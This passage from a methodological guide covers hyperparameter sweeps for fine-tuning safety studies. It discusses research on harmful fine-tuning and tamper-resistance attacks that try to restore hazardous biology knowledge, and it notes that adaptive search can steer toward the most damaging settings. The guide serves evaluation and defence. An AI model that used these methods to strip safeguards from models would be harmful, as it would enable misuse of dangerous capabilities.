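Switching to a constant rate to save compute may change the behaviour under study. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one dataset for eight epochs with decay and again at a constant rate. The loss on held-out examples was nearly the same, 0.14 with decay and 0.13 at a constant rate. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions, the decayed run scored 0.39 and the constant run 0.15. A single pair of runs about instruction-following can't establish whether refusals respond in the same way. If they do, constant-rate checkpoints would overstate the damage done by users who train with decay.

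As a compromise, runs of different lengths can share their constant-rate steps if the schedule holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only over the last fifth of the run. One constant-rate run of 800 steps can supply the starting points for decay phases of 20, 60 and 200 steps, which branch off at steps 80, 240 and 800. This produces runs of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, each with a full decay phase, for a total of 1,080 training steps.

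### When to stop and measure

Comparing conditions requires a rule for when to measure them. The simplest rule is to measure them all after the same number of steps. This is easy to budget for, but one condition may have learned much more than another by then, and which condition looks better may depend on the number chosen.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the best evidence of that dependence. They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five harmless datasets for five epochs. Four have answers that a program can check: school mathematics (GSM8k), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). The fifth is a subset of Alpaca. They used two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, for a total of 80 configurations. After each epoch, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from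 four sources and counted the responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

Harmfulness often rose in the first one or two epochs and fell later. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were roughly as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B, which started with 27% harmful responses, had generally become safer. Only the smallest Llama ended less safe on average. Stopping after one epoch could therefore show a loss of safety that is small or absent after five.

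Some of these scores are hard to trust because models trained on ARC or BoolQ often gave meaningless one-character or one-word replies, which Llama Guard tends to mislabel as harmful. The scores swung most for the Qwen models on those two datasets. The most accurate Qwen3-4B checkpoint on ARC had a harmfulness score of 48.7%, far above the original model's 27%, but much of that increase is probably due to mislabeling. Even when the replies were coherent, the results depended on the test. Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8k ended safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of prompts selected for clearly harmful intent.

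The models might have recovered later because they trained for longer or because the learning rate came down. The rate decayed linearly over the run, and the scores for each epoch appear to come from checkpoints of a single five-epoch run. If so, the rate was still about 84% of its peak after the first epoch and zero after the fifth. Separate runs of each length, or runs at a constant rate, would distinguish the two explanations. The number of steps per epoch also differs between datasets, from about 138 on ARC to 797 on Alpaca at the usual batch size of 16.

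### Matching task performance

A second stopping rule is to compare conditions at equal task performance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for a similar approach. Practitioners normally choose settings by their results on held-out examples, so safety studies should also use a capability goal to choose theirs. Otherwise the choice of rate, rank and epochs is arbitrary, and a defence can look safe only because it stops the model from learning.

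Their test of SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the LoRA update after training to preserve safety, shows why this matters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset and checkpoint | Accuracy (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, most accurate LoRA | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8k, safest SafeLoRA | 49.7 | 2.5 |
| GSM8k, most accurate SafeLoRA | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Science10k, most accurate LoRA | 74.1 | 3.6 |
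| Science10k, safest SafeLoRA | 67.7 | 3.3 |
| Science10k, most accurate SafeLoRA | 69.9 | 6.7 |

On GSM8k, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint lost almost 19 points of accuracy, but another checkpoint with nearly the same accuracy as LoRA kept most of the safety gain. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was less accurate and less safe than LoRA. Reporting only the safest checkpoint would have hidden this difference between the datasets.

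The argument is sound for comparisons between defences, but a capability goal is a more limited guide to training settings than it seems. The study selected only the rank, the layers and the epoch by accuracy, and kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. Alpaca, the dataset that safety researchers use most often, has no standard measure of success on which to base such a goal. On ARC, a model needs to produce only one letter, so selecting for accuracy can favour a checkpoint that has stopped writing sentences.

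Task performance may also not point to a single stopping point. In the epoch study by O'Neill and colleagues, the loss on held-out examples was lowest by about two epochs and then rose, but a judge of task quality rated the eight-epoch models as good or better. Choosing by loss would select the two-epoch model, while choosing by judged quality could select the eight-epoch one. The two can behave very differently outside the task. One fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 on IFEval after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

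A capability goal therefore suits claims about what ordinary users will get, as long as the experimenter names the measure in advance and reports the safety of other settings that perform almost as well. It doesn't suit claims about resistance to attack, since an attacker may not care about accuracy on school mathematics. It is also hard to use for comparing datasets, because 70% on GSM8k and 70% on BoolQ don't represent equal amounts of learning.

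The third option is to report the whole curve. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, scored models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks meant to restore hazardous biology knowledge. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. At each check they multiplied a safety score by a general capability score, then took the area under the curve. Multiplying the scores prevents a broken model from ranking first. Of the three defences they compared, TAR had the highest safety but had lost so much capability that it ranked last of the eleven models.

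Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, which a measurement at the end would miss. The area under the curve can also hide such changes, because a brief failure barely lowers it. For a resistance claim, the worst point on the curve matters more. Reporting the full curve requires extra evaluations but, at a constant learning rate, no extra training, so it is usually the best choice when evaluation takes little compute. Readers can then apply either of the other two rules to the published scores.

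### When the step limit is part of the claim

No experiment can show that a safeguard survives unlimited training, so any claim that it resists fine-tuning has to include a step limit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text about dual-use biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

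The step limit implies the token limit, because 10,000 steps with 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens come to at most 328 million tokens. Stating both still helps, because an attacker with batches of 64 could process four times as much text in the same number of steps.

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether this is enough. They write that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little. They expect data to be the harder obstacle, since the dataset and tests they borrowed reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. That is a reasonable argument for the token limit, but not for assuming that an attacker would stop at 10,000 steps, because an attacker can reuse the same text.

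The evidence is weaker on learning rate than on step count. The paper gives a single rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for its four attacks, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. If the outcome depends roughly on rate times steps, an attacker using 2 × 10⁻⁴ might get as far in 1,000 steps as these attacks did in 10,000. The LoRA attacks were also mild by the tenfold rule. The result supports a claim of resistance to 10,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16. Extending that claim to "any learning rate up to 10⁻³" would require runs at higher rates, and testing six rates for 10,000 steps each would take 60,000 steps per seed.

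### Leaving cells out of the grid

The corners of a full grid of learning rates and step counts are often uninformative. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough guide to how far each combination moves the model.

| Rate | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 0.0096 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
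| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.2 |

The lowest rate with the fewest steps will probably leave the model almost unchanged, so it is the first cell to drop. Its two neighbours, where the rate times the step count is about 0.003, come next. Dropping all three removes a sixth of the runs but only 500 of 8,400 training steps, or 6%. If the short cells are checkpoints of longer runs, dropping them saves only evaluations, not training. Dropping the opposite corner, the highest rate with the most steps, saves more. Stopping that rate at 300 steps saves 1,000 steps with separate runs, or 700 of 6,000 with checkpoints. A short run at that rate can show whether the model still writes coherently before the long one starts.

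At least one cell with a low learning rate and few steps should stay in the grid to show that the safety score starts from the original model's level. The product of learning rate and step count is only a rough guide. In Vishnubhotla's experiments, harmfulness often peaked early, so short runs at moderate rates may be the most harmful in the grid and are worth keeping. Running two cells with the same product, such as 10⁻⁴ for 1,000 steps and 10⁻³ for 100, is a quick way to check whether the guide holds for the model being fine-tuned.

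Incomplete grids also distort averages. Suppose compliance with harmful requests after 100 steps is 2%, 2%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 30% across the six rates. The average is 12.7%, or 18% without the two lowest rates. Comparing the 18% with a 1,000-step average over all six rates would make short training look more harmful than it is. Comparing step counts only at the rates they share avoids the problem.

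Skipping the lowest learning rates with the fewest steps does little to weaken a claim that fine-tuning has an effect, because the claim can name the settings where the effect appears. A claim that fine-tuning has no effect, or that a model resists it, covers every combination of learning rate and step count within its stated limits, including untested ones. If the sweep omits the highest rate with the most steps, the claim has to exclude that combination too, unless the shorter run at that rate has already left the model useless to an attacker.

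## Grid, random and adaptive search

A full grid over learning rate and step count is feasible because only two things vary. Fine-tuning has many more hyperparameters, which are values set before training, such as batch size, LoRA rank, warmup length and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training). A grid tests every combination, so testing four values for each of five hyperparameters takes 1,024 runs. Random search draws each run's values at random from chosen ranges, and adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next setting. The right choice depends on how many hyperparameters vary and whether the researcher wants the best setting or the whole curve.

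### The argument for random search

The standard argument against grids comes from Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. It has four premises.

1. Only a few hyperparameters have much effect on the result.
2. The experimenter doesn't know in advance which ones, because they differ from one dataset to the next.
3. A grid tests only a few values of each hyperparameter and repeats each value many times.
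4. Random draws almost never repeat a value, so every run tests a new value of whichever hyperparameter matters.

For the same number of runs, random search therefore tests more values of the hyperparameters that matter. Here are nine grid runs and nine random runs, with learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² and dropout between 0 and 0.1. The random values are made up.

| Run | Grid: rate | Grid: dropout | Random: rate | Random: dropout |
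|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.05 |
| 7 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.05 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.07 |
| 9 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 |

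If dropout makes little difference, the grid has tested three learning rates and the random search has tested nine. The grid's three runs at each rate then act as rough repeats, and averaging them reduces some of the chance variation, but they provide no information about the rates in between.

Lee and colleagues tested twelve learning rates for LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, and the best three scored between 19.7% and 20.5%. A grid of three rates spaced tenfold apart includes one of the best three in three of its four possible positions, or 75% of the time. Nine random draws from the twelve rates include at least one of the best three with probability 1 − (9/12)⁹, or about 92%.

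### What Bergstra and Bengio found

Bergstra and Bengio's main experiment used small neural networks on eight image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. Larochelle and colleagues had earlier tuned such networks with grids that averaged 100 runs per task. Bergstra and Bengio drew settings for seven hyperparameters at random from roughly the same ranges, and eight random runs matched or beat the grids.

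They then added choices about how to prepare the images, which brought the total to nine hyperparameters. Many of the new options were harmful, so random search now needed 32 runs to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better results than the narrower search had. A grid covering just four levels of one new option would have taken about 500 runs per task.

To test the first two premises, they fitted a statistical model that estimated how strongly each of the original seven hyperparameters affected accuracy. Between one and four mattered on each task, always including the learning rate. The others varied. For example, the number of hidden units mattered for plain rectangles, and a penalty on large weights mattered for rotated digits. A grid with four values of each of four hyperparameters would take 256 runs and might still leave out a hyperparameter that matters for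 the next task.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of model with up to 32 hyperparameters. Larochelle's group had tuned these by hand with help from small grids, averaging 41 runs per task. Random search with 128 runs found a better model on one task, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. An expert who learns from each result can therefore find a better model than random search does, in fewer runs.

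Each run in a random search is also an independent draw, so a researcher can stop early, add runs later or drop a crashed run without leaving the design incomplete. To study one hyperparameter in a controlled experiment, Bergstra and Bengio recommend drawing one set of random values for the others and reusing that set for each value of the one under study. A safety researcher comparing two datasets could likewise train on each at the same 30 random settings.

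### How many random runs are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the sampled space counts as good. One random run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In random search, 59 runs give a 95% chance of trying at least one setting in the best 5%, regardless of the number of hyperparameters.

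| Random runs | Chance of a setting in the best 5% | In the best 10% | In the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| 59 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A setting can rank in the best 5% without scoring within 5% of the best result. The score that this rank guarantees depends on how accuracy varies across the search space. If 2% of the space gives 20% accuracy and the rest gives 10%, some settings in the best 5% reach only half the top score. If accuracy is close to its maximum over half the space, almost any setting in that half is good enough.

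The guarantee also depends on the ranges. If a researcher doubles the search space by adding learning rates so high that they always break the model, the best 5% of the new space is the best 10% of the old one. The same 59 runs therefore guarantee less. The formula also assumes that the researcher can recognise the best setting afterwards, which is harder when scores vary between seeds.

### When only learning rate and step count vary

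The argument for random search is much weaker for the sweeps in the previous two sections. The researcher already knows that both hyperparameters can matter, especially the learning rate, so the grid can include more learning rates than step counts, such as six rates and three step counts. If checkpoints from one constant-rate run supply all the step counts, the researcher only has to choose the learning rate for each run.

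On a single axis, random draws leave large gaps. If n draws fall on a range of length R, the expected largest gap, counting those at the two ends, is

[R / (n + 1)] × [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)].

For eight learning rates over three powers of ten, this gives a gap of (3/9) × 2.83, or about 0.94 of a power of ten, so the rates on either side are almost nine times apart. An even grid of eight rates that includes both ends of the range has gaps of 3/7, or 0.43 of a power of ten, so each rate is 2.7 times the one before.

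A sweep with a gap that large can miss a change in safety. In the invented example from the section on learning rates, compliance with harmful requests rises steeply between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, a band 0.6 powers of ten wide. Eight random draws all miss this band about 17% of the time, while the even grid always has at least one rate inside it.

A grid also needs fewer runs than random search when the goal is to find the best learning rate. If the best 5% of the range forms a single band, a grid of 20 rates, one at the midpoint of each twentieth of the range, is certain to include a rate in that band. Random search needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of doing so.

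A grid over learning rate and step count repeats itself if the result depends mainly on the product of the two. Six rates and three step counts, all spaced by a factor of about three, give 18 cells but only eight distinct products, while 18 random draws would give 18. However, the repeated products let the experimenter check the assumption that the product is what matters, and random search would rarely provide a matching pair for this.

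Bergstra and Bengio acknowledge that random search is slightly less efficient than grid search when few hyperparameters vary, and they describe grids as reliable in one or two dimensions. A grid is therefore the better choice for plotting a curve over learning rate, or a surface over learning rate and step count.

Random search becomes more useful as a researcher adds batch size, rank, warmup and other hyperparameters of uncertain importance. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs over six hyperparameters. Random search would test 60 values of each, while a grid would test only about two, since 60 to the power of 1/6 is 1.98, and two learning rates are too few to show that a peak exists.

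### Quasi-random search

Quasi-random search keeps the main advantage of random search, which is trying many different values of every hyperparameter, while avoiding large gaps. It places points using low-discrepancy sequences, which cover a space evenly. A simple example is the Halton sequence, which writes the run number in binary for the first hyperparameter and puts the digits after the point in reverse order. Run 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Run 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4, and run 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 3/4. The second hyperparameter uses base three in the same way. These are the first seven runs with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² and dropout from 0 to 0.18.

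| Run | Position on rate axis | Learning rate | Position on dropout axis | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2/3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1/9 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4/9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7/9 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2/9 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5/9 | 0.10 |

All seven learning rates are different, and neighbouring ones differ by a factor of about 2.4 (10^0.375), which is close to the spacing in the even grid. The dropout values are also all different and evenly spaced.

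*Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) tested a randomised sequence of this kind on language and image models. One set of experiments tuned three hyperparameters over very wide ranges. Random search would have needed about 4.5 times as many runs to match the sequence's results at 5 to 12 runs, but only about 13% more to match them at 25 to 145 runs. The sequence's advantage is therefore greatest when the budget is small and the ranges are wide.

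The sequence is less dependable at the smallest budgets, however. It failed on the image task with fewer than five runs, and Bousquet and colleagues suggest Latin hypercube sampling for budgets under ten. This method divides each hyperparameter's range into as many equal parts as there are runs, then uses each part once, in shuffled order. In their language experiments, it beat random search at every budget and was the best method below 11 runs. But it was no better than random search in Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the problem.

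Bousquet and colleagues consider the plain Halton sequence risky and recommend shuffling its digits and shifting all the points by a random amount. They also advise putting the most important hyperparameter first, because later ones use larger bases and take more runs to cover evenly. In fine-tuning, the most important one is normally the learning rate.

*Quasi-random search*, a page in Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, recommends the method for exploring a problem before trying to find the best setting. One reason, especially relevant to safety, is that the method chooses settings without using any score, so a researcher can change the measure afterwards without training again. The researcher can use the same models to find which settings give the best accuracy, which lead to the most compliance with harmful requests, and how the two are related.

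The result of a search still depends partly on luck when its trials are evenly spaced. Google tuned an image model with 100 runs, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of those runs to simulate smaller budgets. The best result varied much more across sets of six runs than across sets of 20. Even with 20 runs, the gap between a very lucky search and a very unlucky one was probably larger than the usual variation between seeds, which was about 0.1 percentage points on an error rate of 23%.

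### Adaptive search

Bayesian optimisation is the best-known kind of adaptive search. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*). For each untested setting, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is generally larger further from the settings already tested. An acquisition function combines the two into one number. The search tests the setting with the highest number, adds the result to the data and repeats.

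A simple acquisition function is the predicted score plus τ times the uncertainty, where τ controls how much the search explores. Suppose the model predicts 20% accuracy with an uncertainty of 0.5 points at a learning rate near the current best, and 15% with an uncertainty of 4 points at a distant rate. With τ at 2, the values are 21 and 23, so the search tries the distant rate. With τ at 0.1, they are 20.05 and 15.4, so it stays close to the current best.

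The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is an adaptive method that divides earlier runs into better and worse groups, then looks for settings that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) reported that random search was unreliable for deep belief networks and that two adaptive methods found significantly better results than any published before.

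These methods need enough runs to learn from. In the widely used tuning program Optuna, both TPE and Gaussian-process search make ten random runs by default before they start using the results. With those defaults, a sweep of only eight runs would be a random search.

Adaptive search also takes longer because each choice depends on earlier results. Forty two-hour runs take 80 hours in sequence, but eight machines can finish them in 10 hours if the settings are chosen in advance. Google says adaptive methods rarely beat a quasi-random search with twice the budget, especially when many runs happen in parallel, though it calls its evidence anecdotal and accepts that there are exceptions. It considers Bayesian optimisation much more attractive when only a few runs can happen in parallel but many can happen in sequence.

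### Why adaptive search draws poor curves

An adaptive search saves runs by avoiding settings that look unpromising, so it provides little information about them. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* with a test function of two variables. Unlike uniform random draws, Bayesian optimisation sampled promising regions heavily and others thinly. The statistical model still produces a complete curve, but the curve is partly guesswork in the thinly sampled regions. The researchers therefore added uncertainty bands and divided the space to separate reliable parts of the curve from unreliable ones.

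In a safety sweep, the region that an adaptive search neglects may be the important one. In the hypothetical compliance example, an adaptive search for the highest accuracy would soon concentrate near the accuracy peak and miss the rise in compliance at lower learning rates, just as a narrow grid around the peak would.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (2022), changes the search to make the curves more accurate as well. In its benchmarks, the estimated effects became more reliable, and the search for a good setting was no less efficient. For one or two hyperparameters, though, an even grid is a simpler way to get accurate curves.

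Adaptive search is much better suited to looking for a single failure. If it maximises compliance with harmful requests, it moves towards the most damaging settings, and one failure is enough to refute a claim that the model is resistant. Safety testers have used a 40-trial adaptive search for this. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because it may have moved away from the dangerous settings after one unlucky run.

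Adaptive search also makes conditions harder to compare. Separate searches on two datasets will choose different settings, so the researcher can't compare the datasets setting by setting. Google prefers quasi-random search when the conditions are part of the search space, because it samples each condition equally.

### Language models as tuners

A language model can also choose the next setting, using general knowledge about training that a statistical model lacks. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine tuning methods on a small language model with about 50 million weights. They gave each method 24 hours of training time, in five-minute runs, and repeated every search with three seeds. Most methods chose values for 14 hyperparameters, but one let a language model rewrite the training code.

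The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting setting scored about 0.991.

| Tuner | Best score, mean of three searches | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
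| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing values | 0.9904 | 1% |

CMA-ES is a classical method that samples settings from a probability distribution and shifts and reshapes that distribution after each result. Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model, which can replace its suggestion on 30% of runs. Centaur did best, and classical methods beat language models that only chose values. The difference between TPE and a code-editing Opus 4.6 was far smaller than the variation between searches.

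When Qwen3.5-27B chose the values, it hardly improved on the starting setting because it stayed too close to that setting. Its values were much less spread out than those of any other method measured. Random search strayed too far from the starting setting and lost more than half its runs to memory failures. Fine-tuning sweeps that vary only learning rate and step count don't cause these failures, so random search would probably do relatively better there.

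*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, June 2026) found that a language model's early lead over random search can come from its starting point. On eight tabular datasets, the language-model tuner scored 88.7% after one evaluation and random search scored 83.7%, but the tuner's first evaluation used a fixed default setting that the model had not chosen. The model's suggestions added 0.4 points over the next 11 evaluations and did not improve the score on held-out test data. When random search started from the same default, it caught up within five evaluations and was 0.37 points ahead after 12. A sensible default or previously published setting is therefore worth including in any search.

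The results of *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) favour language models over random search and TPE when there are very few runs. Each method had five runs after a baseline on 30 machine-learning tasks. On the paper's scale, 0 matches the baseline and 1 reaches the published reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

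The scoring makes this gap look larger than it would be in practice. It counts only the fifth run, although a researcher would normally keep the best of the five. The last run of a random search is another random draw, and with Optuna's default settings all five TPE runs would be random too. The language models also saw training logs and a description of the task. Even so, feedback clearly helped. When Huai and colleagues withheld the results of the five runs from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

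Two later papers also report gains. Brunzema and colleagues let a language model accept or override each suggestion from a Bayesian optimisation program and change the search ranges. This combination matched standard Bayesian optimisation without prior knowledge of the problem and did better with useful written background. It also beat Centaur. *Prior or Feedback?* (October 2026) tuned networks that learn to solve physics equations. In five of six comparisons, the networks tuned by a language model in 20 runs had lower test error than those tuned by TPE in 25.

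Together, these results suggest that a language model's prior knowledge helps most when there are few runs, and that combining it with a classical method is safer than relying on it alone. The strongest models named in these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the latest, so newer ones may do better. All these studies measured how well a tuner finds a good result, but none tested whether its runs also give an accurate picture of the settings it passes over, which a null claim about safety needs.

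Giving a language model more freedom can produce much larger gains, but it also changes the experiment. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), also from October, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with and without permission to alter the method. On one benchmark, its improvement was 46.4 when it could replace the underlying model and 4.3 when it could only tune hyperparameters. On another, its improvement was 64.4 when it rewrote the loss and 4.6 when it could only tune hyperparameters. In a safety sweep, the model and the loss have to stay the same across settings, so only the smaller gains from tuning hyperparameters are available.

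## Coarse-to-fine refinement and stopping weak runs early

A sweep can give more of its compute budget to promising settings. Coarse-to-fine refinement tests widely spaced settings first, then adds closer ones around the best. Early stopping starts many runs and ends the weak ones before they finish. Both methods use early results to decide where the rest of the compute goes, so both fail when the early results are misleading.

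### Adding rates beside the best one

A coarse grid from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² with a ratio of 3.16 has seven learning rates. Suppose 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ scores best. Refinement adds the midpoint on each side of it, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. After nine runs, the rates around the best one are a factor of 1.78 apart, whereas an even grid with that spacing takes 13 runs. A second round would reduce the factor to 1.33 after 11 runs in total, compared with 25 for an even grid.

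In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) first tested learning rates a factor of two apart, then added one rate on each side of the best, a factor of 1.41 away.

The method also works on the Gemma results from the section on learning rates. Testing every second rate from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ upwards takes six runs, and the best of them scores 19.83% at 1.1 × 10⁻³. Testing the rates on either side of that one finds the 20.46% peak, for a total of eight runs instead of twelve.

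Refinement relies on two assumptions. The first is that the curve has one peak. If it has two, the coarse grid may sample the lower peak near its top and the higher peak only halfway up, so refinement will search around the wrong peak. The second is that chance variation between runs is smaller than the difference in score between neighbouring rates. In this invented example, scores from runs at the same rate have a standard deviation of 1 point.

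| Learning rate | True average accuracy (%) | Result of one run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| 10⁻³ | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ happened to score two points above the average for that rate, so the researcher next tests 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and tries nothing near the best learning rate, which is ten times higher. The researcher may well report 20.5% for a rate that averages 18.5%.

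This kind of luck is fairly common. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so a rate that is truly 1.5 points worse beats the best one about 14% of the time. With three runs at each rate, that falls to 3%. Repeating only the two or three leading rates before refining reduces this risk and takes little extra compute. Google similarly warns against adopting a change because of one lucky configuration. Luck does less harm when the winner is next to the best rate on the grid. If 10⁻⁴ had beaten 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, refinement would still have tested the rate between them.

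Noise also limits how far refinement is useful. Near a smooth peak, the loss in score grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so halving the spacing cuts the score difference between the best learning rate and its neighbours to a quarter. LoRA's best rate on Gemma beat its neighbours by about 0.7 points. At half the spacing, the difference would be about 0.17 points, while single runs varied by 0.79. Separating the mean scores of two neighbouring rates by two standard errors would then take about 170 runs at each rate.

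### Successive halving

Successive halving trains many settings briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest to twice as many steps, and repeats until one is left. Here is the calculation for 16 runs with a limit of 800 steps, when each remaining run continues from its last checkpoint.

| Round | Runs | Each run reaches step | New training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 400 |
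| 3 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 | 800 | 400 |

The total is 2,400 steps, compared with 12,800 for training all 16 runs to the end. The method also works with a decaying learning rate, as long as every run follows the 800-step schedule from the start. The early checkpoints then serve only to rank the runs.

Stopping the worse of two runs early is certain to be right only when both are close enough to their final losses. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) shows that each must be within less than half the gap between those final losses. If two runs will end at 1.00 and 1.10, their order is settled once each is less than 0.05 from its own final loss. Runs that end closer together or settle more slowly need more training before one is stopped.

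In practice, people cut much earlier than this, assuming that the eventual best run is probably already in the better half. But Jamieson's online introduction to the method, *Hyperband*, points out that small learning rates tend to look worse after a few steps and may still win in the end. The noisy curve from the section on step counts behaves this way. After 50 steps, the expected error is 0.053 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.37 at a rate of 0.01. The lower rate overtakes at about step 150 and finishes well ahead. A cut at step 50 or 100 could discard it, while a first cut at step 200 would keep it.

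### Hyperband

Hyperband deals with this uncertainty by running successive halving several times, with the first cut at a different point each time. Each version is called a bracket. These are the brackets for the same limits of 50 and 800 steps.

| First cut at step | Runs started | Runs finished | New training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2,300 |
| 200 | 7 | 1 | 2,400 |
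| 400 | 5 | 2 | 2,800 |
| No cut | 5 | 5 | 4,000 |

Together the brackets try 43 settings in 13,900 steps, the equivalent of about 17 complete runs. The brackets that cut runs early cover many settings, and those that cut later give slow starters time to improve. However, each bracket normally draws its own random settings, so a low learning rate gets that extra time only if a later-cutting bracket happens to include it. In a sweep over a few chosen rates, a simpler safeguard is to always continue the run at the next rate below the current leader's.

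When Li and colleagues tuned a small network for classifying handwritten digits, the best of five brackets fell between the most and least aggressive, and Hyperband did almost as well as that bracket. On three harder image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, but repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better than Hyperband on two of them.

Those searches covered eight hyperparameters, with initial learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5, so many settings were probably bad enough to identify early. Stopping runs early would save much less compute in a fine-tuning sweep of seven plausible learning rates, because fewer runs are bad and the good ones end with similar results.

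### Predicting a run from its first fifth

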